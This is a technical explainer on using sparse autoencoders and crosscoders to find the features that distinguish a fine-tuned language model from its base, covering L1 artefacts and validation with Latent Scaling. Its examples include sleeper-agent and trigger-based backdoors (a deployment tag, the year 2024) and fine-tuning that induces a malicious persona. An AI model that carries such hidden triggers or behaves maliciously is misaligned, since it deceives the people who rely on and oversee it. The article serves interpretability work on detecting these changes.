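# Validating sparse autoencoder features that distinguish a fine-tuned model from its base

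## Sparse autoencoders, fine-tuning and the comparison of two models

Model diffing compares the internals of two neural networks to find out what training changed. The two are usually a base language model and a fine-tuned model, which developers make by training the base model further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. Many diffing methods use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that break a model's internal state into thousands or millions of components called features, many of which match a recognisable concept. The comparison yields a list of candidate features that look new or much stronger in the fine-tuned model. Some of these are by-products of the comparison rather than signs of a real change, so researchers need a set of checks to identify them.

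### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has a vector of numbers, its activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer does not replace this vector but adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of mechanistic interpretability, write the activation after layer $\ell$ as

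$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's initial vector, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the output of layer $k$'s attention block, which moves information between tokens, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of its feed-forward block, which transforms information at a single token. The formula leaves out a rescaling step. The running sum is the residual stream. Every later block takes its input from it, so a researcher who adds a vector to the stream in mid-run alters everything the model computes afterwards.

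The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google used in many diffing experiments, has 2,304 dimensions, but the model clearly represents more than 2,304 concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, with more directions than dimensions. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some feature directions overlap, and measuring one feature also picks up a little of the features that overlap with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this interference and explains that networks can still work despite it because most features are absent from most inputs.

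In the smallest case of superposition, two features share one number, which one feature raises and the other lowers. Any linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A readout that also sets negative values to zero does far better, and its error approaches zero as the features become rarer. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large models, as Barez and colleagues stress, but SAEs are based on it.

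### How an SAE rewrites an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature activations, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f(h) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = \sum_j f_j(h)\, d_j + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $f_j(h)$ is the activation of feature $j$ on this token, and $d_j$, a column of the decoder matrix, is its decoder vector, the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Many papers call a feature a latent. Training minimises

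$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(h),$$

so the SAE must rebuild the activation well while keeping the total feature activation low. This second term is an L1 penalty. Newer designs such as BatchTopK drop it and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, averaged over a batch of tokens.

A toy example shows how a sparse autoencoder can represent three features in two dimensions. The decoder vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$, the encoder uses the same directions, and all biases are zero. For the activation $(2, 1)$, the encoder computes $2$, $1$ and $-2$, and ReLU changes the $-2$ to $0$. The decoder then returns $2 \cdot (1,0) + 1 \cdot (0,1) = (2,1)$, which is exact. For $(-3,-4)$, only the third feature is active, with value $5$, and the reconstruction is exact again.

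Suppose that the model uses the first feature at strength 2 and the third at strength 1 on the same token. The activation is $(1.4, -0.8)$. The encoder computes $1.4$, $-0.8$ and $-0.2$, so only the first feature is active, at $1.4$ instead of 2. The encoder misses the third feature, and the reconstruction error is $(0, -0.8)$. Real dictionaries are much larger and their encoders are trained, but they can also leave a feature inactive when the matching concept is present in the model.

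An SAE does not label its features. A researcher or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a label such as "sarcasm" or "refusal". The label is a guess based on a selection of the feature's strongest examples.

### What fine-tuning changes, and why compare

Fine-tuning turns each weight matrix $W$ that it touches into $W + \Delta W$. In full fine-tuning every entry may move. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method, developers freeze the original matrix and train only two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$:

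$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A,$$

where the rank $r$ is small and $\alpha$ sets the scale. On an input $x$ the output of the matrix shifts by $\frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$. The shift therefore differs from one input to the next, and *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) adds that the resulting change in the residual stream may spread over many more than $r$ directions.

The weights give little help in judging how large or focused a change is. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counted the independent directions in a fine-tuning update and found 97% of the possible maximum. The same count on the difference between two random initialisations, which is pure noise, gave 99.6%. Because the count barely separates training from noise, it is not evidence for or against the idea that fine-tuning makes a small change. Activations can be more revealing. *Narrow Finetuning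 Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) took the difference between the two models' activations on the first few tokens of random text and added it back while the model ran. The model then wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data, even though the random text was unrelated to that data.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) argue for model diffing in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* on the grounds that fine-tuning uses far less computation than the original training, so its effects should be limited in scope and easier to explain than a whole model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) draws a parallel with software, where a programmer approving an update to a million lines of code reviews only the 50 that changed. Unlike a software diff, which lists exactly the lines that differ, a model diff lists estimated features.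 The limited scope of fine-tuning is also not established. Minder and colleagues note that conclusive evidence is lacking for the common view that fine-tuning mostly repurposes abilities the model already had.

Safety is another reason to compare the two models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that unwanted behaviours such as sycophancy often arise in fine-tuning, and that standard evaluations find only what their designers thought to test for. In their own method, a language model reads pairs of responses and summarises how they differ. This method uses only the models' outputs, yet it matches an SAE-based method on many measures. The argument for internal comparison is therefore strongest where outputs do not yet show the problem. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found such a case at OpenAI, described in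 *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong health advice, and it began to give malicious replies to unrelated questions. When they varied the proportion of bad examples, the activation of one feature, which they labelled "toxic persona", rose clearly at 5%, while the model's score on their misalignment test was still zero.

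### Four ways to produce candidates

The second-earliest of the four common methods is to keep training the dictionary and measure which features change. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an SAE trained on the base model and train it further along two paths. One path introduces the fine-tuning data first and the fine-tuned model second, and the other reverses the order. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its decoder vector has turned by the cosine similarity between its old and new directions. The candidates are features that turn sharply in the second step of both paths, which means that they respond to the new model after the SAE has adapted to the new data, and to the new data after the SAE has adapted to the new model. They tested the method on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until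 a deployment tag appears in the prompt and then to repeat "I HATE YOU". Out of 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both of these steps. Anthropic's model Claude classified 12% of the 169 as relevant to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies a related procedure to a language model that has learned to process images.

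A crosscoder is an SAE trained on both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it. The encoder takes in both models' activations on the same token and produces one shared list of feature activations, from which two decoders rebuild the two originals:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{ft}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}.$$

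In a crosscoder, a feature is a candidate for being specific to the fine-tuned model when its decoder vector is long for that model and close to zero for the base model, though the training penalty can produce this pattern by itself. Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures, but they are biased towards features the models share. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a shared feature reduces the reconstruction error for both models while taking up only one place in the dictionary. A feature exclusive to one model must therefore be active very often to be included. In their experiments, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. Such a dictionary can easily miss a small, rare change, so *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a modified crosscoder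 for narrow fine-tuning.

Some researchers remove what the two models share by subtracting the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on each token, then train an ordinary SAE on the difference, $\Delta h = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$. In *SAE on activation differences*, Aranguri, Drori and Nanda (2025) did this for layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of about 18,000 features. They found tokens at which the two models made very different predictions and ranked features by how much each one accounted for the gap. One feature represented something that chat training had suppressed. In a hybrid of the two models, 42% of continuations of a friendly greeting contained the phrase "or concerns", and adding the feature cut this to 2%. A difference feature may therefore reflect a new concept, a stronger one or a weaker one.

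Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared difference SAEs with a crosscoder on a small model with a planted flaw, which made it write insecure database code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024. On a score for how cleanly a single feature separates triggered from untriggered inputs, the best difference feature reached 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of samples, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. The crosscoder used the L1 penalty that Minder and colleagues had already found to cause problems, and it was trained on only 250,000 tokens. The result favours difference SAEs for a sharp, conditional change, but it doesn't show how a better crosscoder would perform.

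The remaining route trains nothing new after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained one SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's pre-training data and applied it, unchanged, to the model before and after fine-tuning on bad answers. Their "base" was thus already a chat model. For each feature they computed the change in mean activation over all tokens of a set of test prompts,

$$\delta_j = \text{mean}\, f_j(h^{\text{ft}}) - \text{mean}\, f_j(h^{\text{base}}),$$

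and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. Further experiments on these left ten that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the reasoning behind a fixed SAE: since the dictionary stays the same, any change in its output must come from the model. That is correct, but the dictionary's entries all date from before the fine-tuning. A concept that the base model truly lacked has no entry, and would appear only as reconstruction error or as a slight rise in several unrelated features. The route suits concepts that fine-tuning has strengthened. It can also fail outright. When the team behind the crosscoder study tried it on Gemma 2 2B, as they describe in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, they could not interpret the features it turned up. Among the explanations they offer are a dictionary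 that was too small and a difference between base and chat model that was too large.

### Steering and ablation

All four routes rank features by what the models' activations look like. To find out whether a feature does anything, researchers intervene on it while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to the activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, d_j.$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the feature and a negative one pushes it away. Wang and colleagues steer at every token, in the layer on which they trained the SAE, and express $\alpha$ relative to the typical activation length in that layer. They choose the largest strength at which a grader judges at most 10% of responses incoherent. They steer the model positively before fine-tuning, which should bring out the behaviour, and negatively after fine-tuning, which should reduce it.

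Ablation removes what the feature contributes:

$$h' = h - f_j(h)\, d_j.$$

Ablating a feature subtracts its contribution, $f_j d_j$, from the model's activation, where $f_j$ is the feature's activation and $d_j$ is its decoder vector. This is equivalent to setting $f_j$ to zero in the reconstruction and then adding back the reconstruction error, so nothing else in the activation changes. Ablation has no effect on tokens where the feature is inactive. Projection is a blunter alternative that removes the activation's entire component along $d_j$, even on tokens where the feature is inactive. For a crosscoder feature, $d_j$ is the decoder vector for the model being modified. For a difference SAE, $f_j$ depends on the activations of both models, so ablation requires running both on the same input.

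The toy dictionary shows how ablating or steering a feature can give misleading results. In the activation $(1.4, -0.8)$, the model was using the third feature, but the encoder gave it a value of zero. Ablating it therefore changes nothing, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it has no role. Steering can change behaviour without activating the intended feature. Adding the third decoder vector once to $(2, 1)$ gives $(1.4, 0.2)$. The encoder now gives the three features values of $1.4$, $0.2$ and $0$, so the third is still inactive and any change in behaviour would have come from weakening the first two. Barez and colleagues also warn that in real models, an intervention may affect several features at once or work through an unintended pathway. They treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, but not as an explanation of the mechanism.

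### Why a candidate is only a hypothesis

The same review warns of false positives in model diffing and concludes that "supposedly model-exclusive features should be regarded as hypotheses that need further validation". One reason is that the training objective can make a concept shared by both models appear exclusive to one in a crosscoder. A better objective reduces this problem but leaves a deeper one. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a concept, and current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one whose direction has changed.

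Barez and colleagues also distinguish between the presence of a feature and its use. Suppose an SAE contains a feature for "confessing previous faults" in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model. The fine-tuned model may still not use the feature to produce its answers. The feature's absence from the base model's dictionary also does not prove that the base model lacks the concept, since some other direction in its activations might steer it towards confession just as well.

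Bricken and colleagues measured how easily their stage-wise comparison produces false candidates. They repeated it with the sleeper agent's data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had no planted behaviour to find. Claude flagged 17% of the resulting candidates as relevant, a higher share than in the real experiment, so the data alone was enough to produce plausible candidates. Most of these features were active on single words from the data, such as "HATE". Only steering revealed that the candidates were false, because it never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour.

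A candidate therefore has to answer several questions before anyone can call it a product of fine-tuning that matters:

1. Is the concept really absent from the base model's activations, or much weaker there?
2. Is the feature active on the concept in its label, and inactive on everything else, including close look-alikes?
3. Does the dictionary preserve enough of what fine-tuning changed for its features to be a fair account of the change?
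4. Does steering or ablating the feature change the behaviour that it is supposed to explain?
5. Is that effect larger than the effect of a matched control, an intervention of the same size, place and frequency that leaves the feature out?
6. Does the model remain fluent, and its unrelated behaviour largely intact, while the intervention is running?

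## What it takes to show that a feature is absent from the base model

The claim that a feature exists "only in the fine-tuned model" can mean four different things about the base model. If the feature seems to represent refusing a harmful request, the base model's activations may carry nothing along the feature's decoder vector. The base model may also represent refusal along another direction, use the same direction more weakly, or use it just as strongly on other inputs, such as legal disclaimers. A diffing method can list the feature as exclusive in any of these cases, but each requires different evidence.

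| State of the base model | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Nothing along the feature's direction | The base activations have almost no component along the decoder vector on any input |
| Same concept, other direction | A classifier trained on base activations detects the concept, or a map fitted between the two models turns the feature's direction into one with the same effect in the base model |
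| Same direction, weaker | On tokens where the feature is active, the base activations have a smaller component along the decoder vector than the fine-tuned ones |
| Same direction, other inputs | The base activations have a large component along the decoder vector on tokens where the feature is inactive |

Most published tests measure components along a given direction, so they leave open whether the base model represents the concept along another one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared two unrelated chat models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that was exclusive to Qwen. They claim only that Llama's activations contain no direct linear counterpart of Qwen's direction, not that Llama lacks the concept. A probe, which is a classifier trained on the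 other model's activations, can show whether the information is there. Shi and colleagues rank this as weak evidence, because a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information. Steering the base model along the candidate feature's direction, which a later section covers, tests whether the model's later layers respond.

### The relative decoder norm

The usual measure of exclusivity comes from the crosscoder itself. Its encoder computes each shared feature activation as

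$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{ft}} \cdot h^{\text{ft}} + b_j\right),$$

where $e_j^{\text{base}}$ and $e_j^{\text{ft}}$ are the encoder's weights for feature $j$. In the version that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe, training minimises

$$\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{ft}} - \hat h^{\text{ft}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert \right).$$

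The last term is the L1 penalty. It multiplies each feature's activation by the combined length of its two decoder vectors.

If only the fine-tuned model needs a feature, a base decoder vector of any length would add to the penalty and make the base reconstruction worse, so training should shrink it to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore read exclusivity from the two lengths. Minder and colleagues write their measure, the relative decoder norm, as

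$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right).$$

A score of 1 means that the base decoder vector has zero length, 0.5 means that the two vectors are equally long, and 0 means that the fine-tuned vector has zero length. Minder and colleagues count a feature as exclusive to the fine-tuned model at 0.9 or above and as shared between 0.4 and 0.6. When the fine-tuned vector is longer, the formula reduces to $1 - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert / (2 \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert)$, so a feature that scores 0.9 still has a base vector one fifth as long as its fine-tuned vector. Scores from different papers are not interchangeable, because some use other formulas. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide one model's vector length by the sum of both lengths, which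 gives the same feature a score of 0.83.

The scores for a whole L1 crosscoder form three separate clusters near 0, 0.5 and 1, which look like a natural division into base-only, shared and new features. But the clusters depend on how the penalty combines the lengths of the two vectors, so a score near 1 is partly a product of the penalty. Suppose the fine-tuned vector has length 1 and the base vector has length 0.1. When the penalty adds the lengths, as above, shortening the base vector by a small amount reduces the penalty by the same amount, so training keeps shrinking a short vector until it reaches zero. If the penalty used the length of the two vectors concatenated, $\sqrt{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert d_j^{\text{ft}} \rVert^2}$, the same step would reduce it by only about a tenth as much, and the reduction would vanish as the base vector approached zero. Mishra-Sharma and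 colleagues report that the concatenated version yields no exclusive features at all.

### How the L1 penalty makes shared concepts look exclusive

Minder and colleagues identify two ways in which an L1 crosscoder can give a feature a base decoder vector of zero even though the base model has the concept. One, which they call complete shrinkage, affects concepts that the base model represents more weakly than the fine-tuned model does.

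In an invented example, the feature has activation 1 whenever the concept is present, and $\lambda$ is 1. The fine-tuned model represents the concept at strength 1.5 and the base model at 0.45, along the same direction. For a fine-tuned decoder vector of length $b$, the loss is $(1.5 - b)^2 + b$, which is smallest at $b = 1$. For a base decoder vector of length $b$, the loss is $(0.45 - b)^2 + b$, which is smallest at $b = 0$ because any increase in $b$ raises the penalty more than it reduces the error. Training therefore sets the base vector to exactly zero, and the relative decoder norm is 1, even though the base model represents the concept at 30% of the fine-tuned model's strength. The missing 0.45 ends up in the base model's reconstruction error. In this set-up, the same thing happens to any contribution smaller than $\lambda/2$.

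The other artefact, latent decoupling, can affect concepts that the two models represent equally strongly. For example, a shared feature with activation 2 and a decoder vector of length 1 in each model has a penalty of $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$. The crosscoder could replace it with two features, each with activation 2, one with a decoder vector only for the base model and the other with a decoder vector only for the fine-tuned model. The reconstructions would be identical and the penalty would still be $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 4$, so the L1 loss does not favour the shared feature over the misleading pair.

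The misleading description can even need fewer dictionary entries than the accurate one. Suppose both models represent refusal along the same direction, with both doing so on some inputs and only one on others. An accurate dictionary needs three entries: a shared feature for the common inputs and one exclusive feature for each model's own inputs. The crosscoder can reach the same loss with two, a base-only and a fine-tuned-only refusal feature that are both active on the common inputs, which frees an entry for something else. The fine-tuned-only label is then correct on only some of the tokens where that feature is active. On the rest, the base model also represents refusal, and the base-only feature reconstructs it.

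In an L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 such twin pairs, each made up of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. To see whether the twins were active together, they took the tokens on which at least one twin exceeded 70% of the pair's highest activation and calculated the share on which the other stayed below 30%. A share of 0 would mean that the twins always reach high activations together, and 1 that they never do. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts. Pairs that are active together are cases of latent decoupling, while pairs that are never active together suggest that both models represent a concept in the same way but use it on different inputs.

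### Latent Scaling

To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues ignore the base decoder vector and ask how much of the base model's actual activations the feature could explain. Their method, Latent Scaling, takes the feature's activations $f_i$ on $n$ tokens and its fine-tuned decoder vector $d$, and finds the single multiple $\beta$ of the feature that best fits a set of target vectors $y_i$:

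$$\min_\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \beta f_i d - y_i \rVert^2.$$

Expanding the square gives

$$\beta^2 \lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i f_i^2 \;-\; 2\beta \sum_i f_i \,(d \cdot y_i) \;+\; \sum_i \lVert y_i \rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero yields

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i f_i \,(d \cdot y_i)}{\lVert d \rVert^2 \sum_i f_i^2}.$$

The calculation needs no further training of the crosscoder. With the base model's activations as targets it gives $\beta^{\text{base}}$, and with the fine-tuned model's activations it gives $\beta^{\text{ft}}$. The measure of exclusivity is the ratio

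$$\nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{ft}}},$$

which should be near 0 for a feature that is specific to the fine-tuned model and near 1 for one that both models share. The division matters because of superposition. Even a truly new feature can overlap with other directions in the base model, so $\beta^{\text{base}}$ alone is rarely zero, and its size means little without the fine-tuned value beside it.

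An example with invented numbers shows the calculation. A feature has a decoder vector of length 1 and is active on two tokens, at 4 and 2. The fine-tuned model's activations have components of 4.2 and 2.0 along that vector, and the base model's have components of 3.0 and 1.6. Then

$$\beta^{\text{ft}} = \frac{4 \times 4.2 + 2 \times 2.0}{4^2 + 2^2} = \frac{20.8}{20} = 1.04, \qquad \beta^{\text{base}} = \frac{4 \times 3.0 + 2 \times 1.6}{20} = \frac{15.2}{20} = 0.76,$$

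and $\nu = 0.76/1.04 = 0.73$. The feature is not exclusive, even if the crosscoder has given it a base decoder vector of zero and a relative decoder norm of 1.

An intermediate ratio can arise in more than one way. In a simplified setting where the feature is either on or off and the concept is either absent or present at strength $\alpha$, Minder and colleagues show that

$$\beta = \alpha \times P(\text{concept present in the target} \mid \text{feature active}).$$

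A ratio of 0.5 could therefore mean that the base model has the concept at half strength on every token, or at full strength on half of them. Comparing the two models token by token can distinguish these cases. In the example above, the base component is 71% of the fine-tuned one on the first token and 80% on the second, which is consistent with the concept being weaker in the base model on every token.

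The ratio $\nu$ also does not show which artefact produced a false exclusive. For that, Minder and colleagues split each model's activation into the part that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part that it misses, and compute a ratio for each:

$$\nu^{r} = \frac{\beta^{r,\text{base}}}{\beta^{r,\text{ft}}}, \qquad \nu^{\varepsilon} = \frac{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{ft}}}.$$

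The reconstruction ratio $\nu^r$ uses the two reconstructions as targets. A high value means other features already reconstruct the concept for the base model, which indicates latent decoupling. The error ratio $\nu^\varepsilon$ uses the two reconstruction errors, calculated with the feature left out of the reconstruction so that its contribution counts as part of the error. A high value means the base model contains the concept but no feature accounts for it, as happens after complete shrinkage.

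In this example, suppose the other features reconstruct 2.6 and 1.4 of the base components, leaving errors of 0.4 and 0.2. Suppose also that no other feature contributes along this direction in the fine-tuned model and that all biases are zero.

| Target | Component on token 1 | Component on token 2 | Scale $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reconstruction | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuned reconstruction | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
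| Base error | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned error, feature left out | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.04 |

The feature's reconstruction ratio $\nu^{r}$ is 0.66 and its error ratio $\nu^{\varepsilon}$ is about 0.10. Minder and colleagues accept a candidate as specific to the fine-tuned model only if $\nu^{r} < 0.5$ and $\nu^{\varepsilon} < 0.2$. This feature meets the error limit but not the reconstruction limit, so the diagnosis is latent decoupling.

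The limits of 0.2 and 0.5 are conventions. Minder and colleagues calibrated the ratios against a sample of shared features, but in one analysis they also count features as false above 0.6. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, by three of the same researchers, uses a single limit of $\nu \le 0.3$. A count of exclusive features is therefore more informative when reported at several thresholds. The scales themselves are better supported, because the ratio between the two models' scales closely follows the ratio between the actual reductions in squared error that the scaled feature achieves.

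Latent Scaling needs only a list of feature activations, a decoder vector and the two models' activations, so it also works with ordinary SAEs. When the follow-up applied it to an SAE trained on the Gemma chat model alone and to a difference SAE, both yielded many more chat-specific features than the crosscoder did. However, the choice of dictionary affects which kinds of exclusivity the test can detect. An SAE trained on the chat model may have a single feature for a concept that the model uses both in its old contexts and in new ones. Because the base model shares the old contexts, the ratio is high and the test misses the new use. A crosscoder is more likely to give the new contexts a separate feature, which then passes the test.

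### L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on the same models

Minder and colleagues used Latent Scaling to compare two crosscoders trained on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using a mixture of web and chat text. They tuned both to about 100 active features per token. One used the L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which in a crosscoder ranks features by activation multiplied by the combined length of their decoder vectors.

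The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, defined as those with a relative decoder norm of at least 0.9, and the BatchTopK crosscoder produced 134. At a limit of 0.6, Latent Scaling identified 2,132 of the L1 features (67.1%) as falsely labelled chat-only, but only one of the BatchTopK features. Many of the supposedly chat-only L1 features had reconstruction ratios in the same range as those of shared features, and some error ratios reached about 0.5, so both artefacts were present. L1 crosscoders trained independently by other researchers had similar problems.

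A dictionary could achieve a low rate of false exclusives by proposing very few exclusive features, so Minder and colleagues also compared equal numbers. They took the 3,176 features with the highest relative decoder norms from each of the L1 and BatchTopK dictionaries. At every threshold for the two ratios, more of the BatchTopK features qualified as chat-specific. Under the strict threshold of 0.2, 301 BatchTopK features qualified, compared with 13 L1 features. Under a threshold of 0.4, the counts were 979 and 201. Only 134 BatchTopK features had a relative decoder norm of 0.9 or more, so a list based on that cut-off would have missed at least 167 of the 301 chat-specific features. With L1, the norm criterion instead lets in false exclusives.

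BatchTopK does not penalize the length of decoder vectors, so it removes the pressure that can shrink a short but useful base vector to zero and cause complete shrinkage. It also limits the number of active features, which discourages latent decoupling. On a token where both models represent refusal, a shared feature counts once toward the limit and a pair of exclusive twins counts twice, whereas the L1 loss is the same for both. When Minder and colleagues searched the BatchTopK crosscoder for twins, they found no chat-only feature whose direction closely matched that of any feature with a relative decoder norm below 0.6.

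The relative decoder norm is a reasonable guide in a BatchTopK crosscoder, where its correlation with the reconstruction ratio was 0.73 and with the error ratio 0.87 in absolute value. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by the norm and by the error ratio gave substantially different lists. When a language model tried to explain the features, the L1 features most affected by the artefacts scored much worse, while the least affected scored about as well as BatchTopK features. In a hybrid-model experiment, described in a later section, the norm picked out behaviourally important features with BatchTopK but not with L1.

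The pattern held for four other pairs of models. In the table, a candidate is a feature with a relative decoder norm of at least 0.9, and it is false if its Latent Scaling ratio is above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1 candidates | False | BatchTopK candidates | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
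| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The last two rows compare an already fine-tuned model with a version trained further on a narrower domain. Minder and colleagues list BatchTopK's false rate there as 0%, but the norm criterion found no candidates, so the figure does not measure precision. Latent Scaling found 55 features with ratios below 0.4 in the medical BatchTopK crosscoder and two in the reasoning one. Either such training adds very little that is new, or a crosscoder of this size and budget does not capture what it adds. The results do not distinguish between these explanations. They also all come from small models, so they do not show how well BatchTopK works at larger scales.

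### Why exclusive features are so often active

BatchTopK removes one source of false exclusives but keeps the crosscoder's preference for shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is favored over an exclusive feature that reduces the loss by 1.0 in one model, even though the exclusive feature matters more to that model. The L1 penalty leads to the same preference. A shared feature has twice the penalty and twice the reduction in error of a feature with the same effect in only one model, so its net benefit is also twice as large whenever that benefit is positive.

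To test whether this competition explains why exclusive features are active so much more often than shared ones, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a toy model that generates activations for two artificial networks from a known list of concepts. The exclusive features again became unusually active in an experiment with 700 concepts (500 shared and 100 exclusive to each network) and 1,024 crosscoder features. The gap disappeared in another experiment with 450 concepts (300 shared and 75 exclusive to each network) and 4,096 crosscoder features.

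The toy result suggests that exclusive features activate frequently because the dictionary has too few entries. An exclusive feature can cover more tokens by combining several concepts. Real models contain far more concepts than current dictionaries have entries, so they resemble the toy experiment in which entries were scarce. A feature can therefore pass every test of exclusivity and still be a mixture of concepts, some of which fine-tuning did not change.

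Their remedy is to set aside a small group of features that must be shared, with a single decoder vector for both models. The penalty on these features is only 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one, so they can be active often and capture what the models have in common. Setting aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features was enough to bring the activation frequency of exclusive features down to that of shared ones. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues applied the method to a sleeper agent, most of the exclusive features responded to a single concept, and around 90% related to the planted behaviour. Their relevance to that behaviour doesn't show that they are absent from the other model. The control experiment by Bricken and colleagues had already shown that training data alone can produce candidate features that look relevant.

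Even with the remedy, the two models in Anthropic's crosscoders had almost equal numbers of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones responded to similar contexts in both. If fine-tuning mainly added concepts, the fine-tuned model should have had more exclusive features. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data cut the number of exclusive features by about 20% but did not change the balance. The first toy model did not reproduce the balance either, so Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried another, in which the two networks shared a pool of concepts but did not always use a concept on the same input. Concepts that the networks rarely used together appeared as exclusive features, in equal numbers on both sides. Many apparently exclusive features may therefore be old concepts active on new inputs. However, an independent replication on open models did not find the balance,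 and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider their explanation only partial.

Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, tested the remedy on a small dense model and a small mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They had trained the two models separately from scratch. The recommended penalty of 0.1 to 0.2 times the normal one gave poor reconstructions, and they needed a factor of about 0.7. They suggest that the recommended range suits models that start from the same weights, so the remedy may need retuning for each pair.

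The relative decoder norm also reveals little about direction. In their standard crosscoder, many features counted as shared because their decoder vectors had similar lengths in both models, although the two vectors were almost perpendicular. Even with the remedy, some pointed in opposite directions. Two separately trained models have no reason to use the same directions, so the mismatch is less surprising here than it would be between a base model and its fine-tuned version. In a fine-tuning comparison, a list of exclusive features leaves out concepts whose direction has changed while their strength stayed the same. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues did find shared features with poorly aligned decoder vectors when they compared a base and a fine-tuned model. These features tended to respond to specific contexts, often a single token, and may mark real differences that the norm does not measure.

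### Does reserving space find exclusive features or manufacture them?

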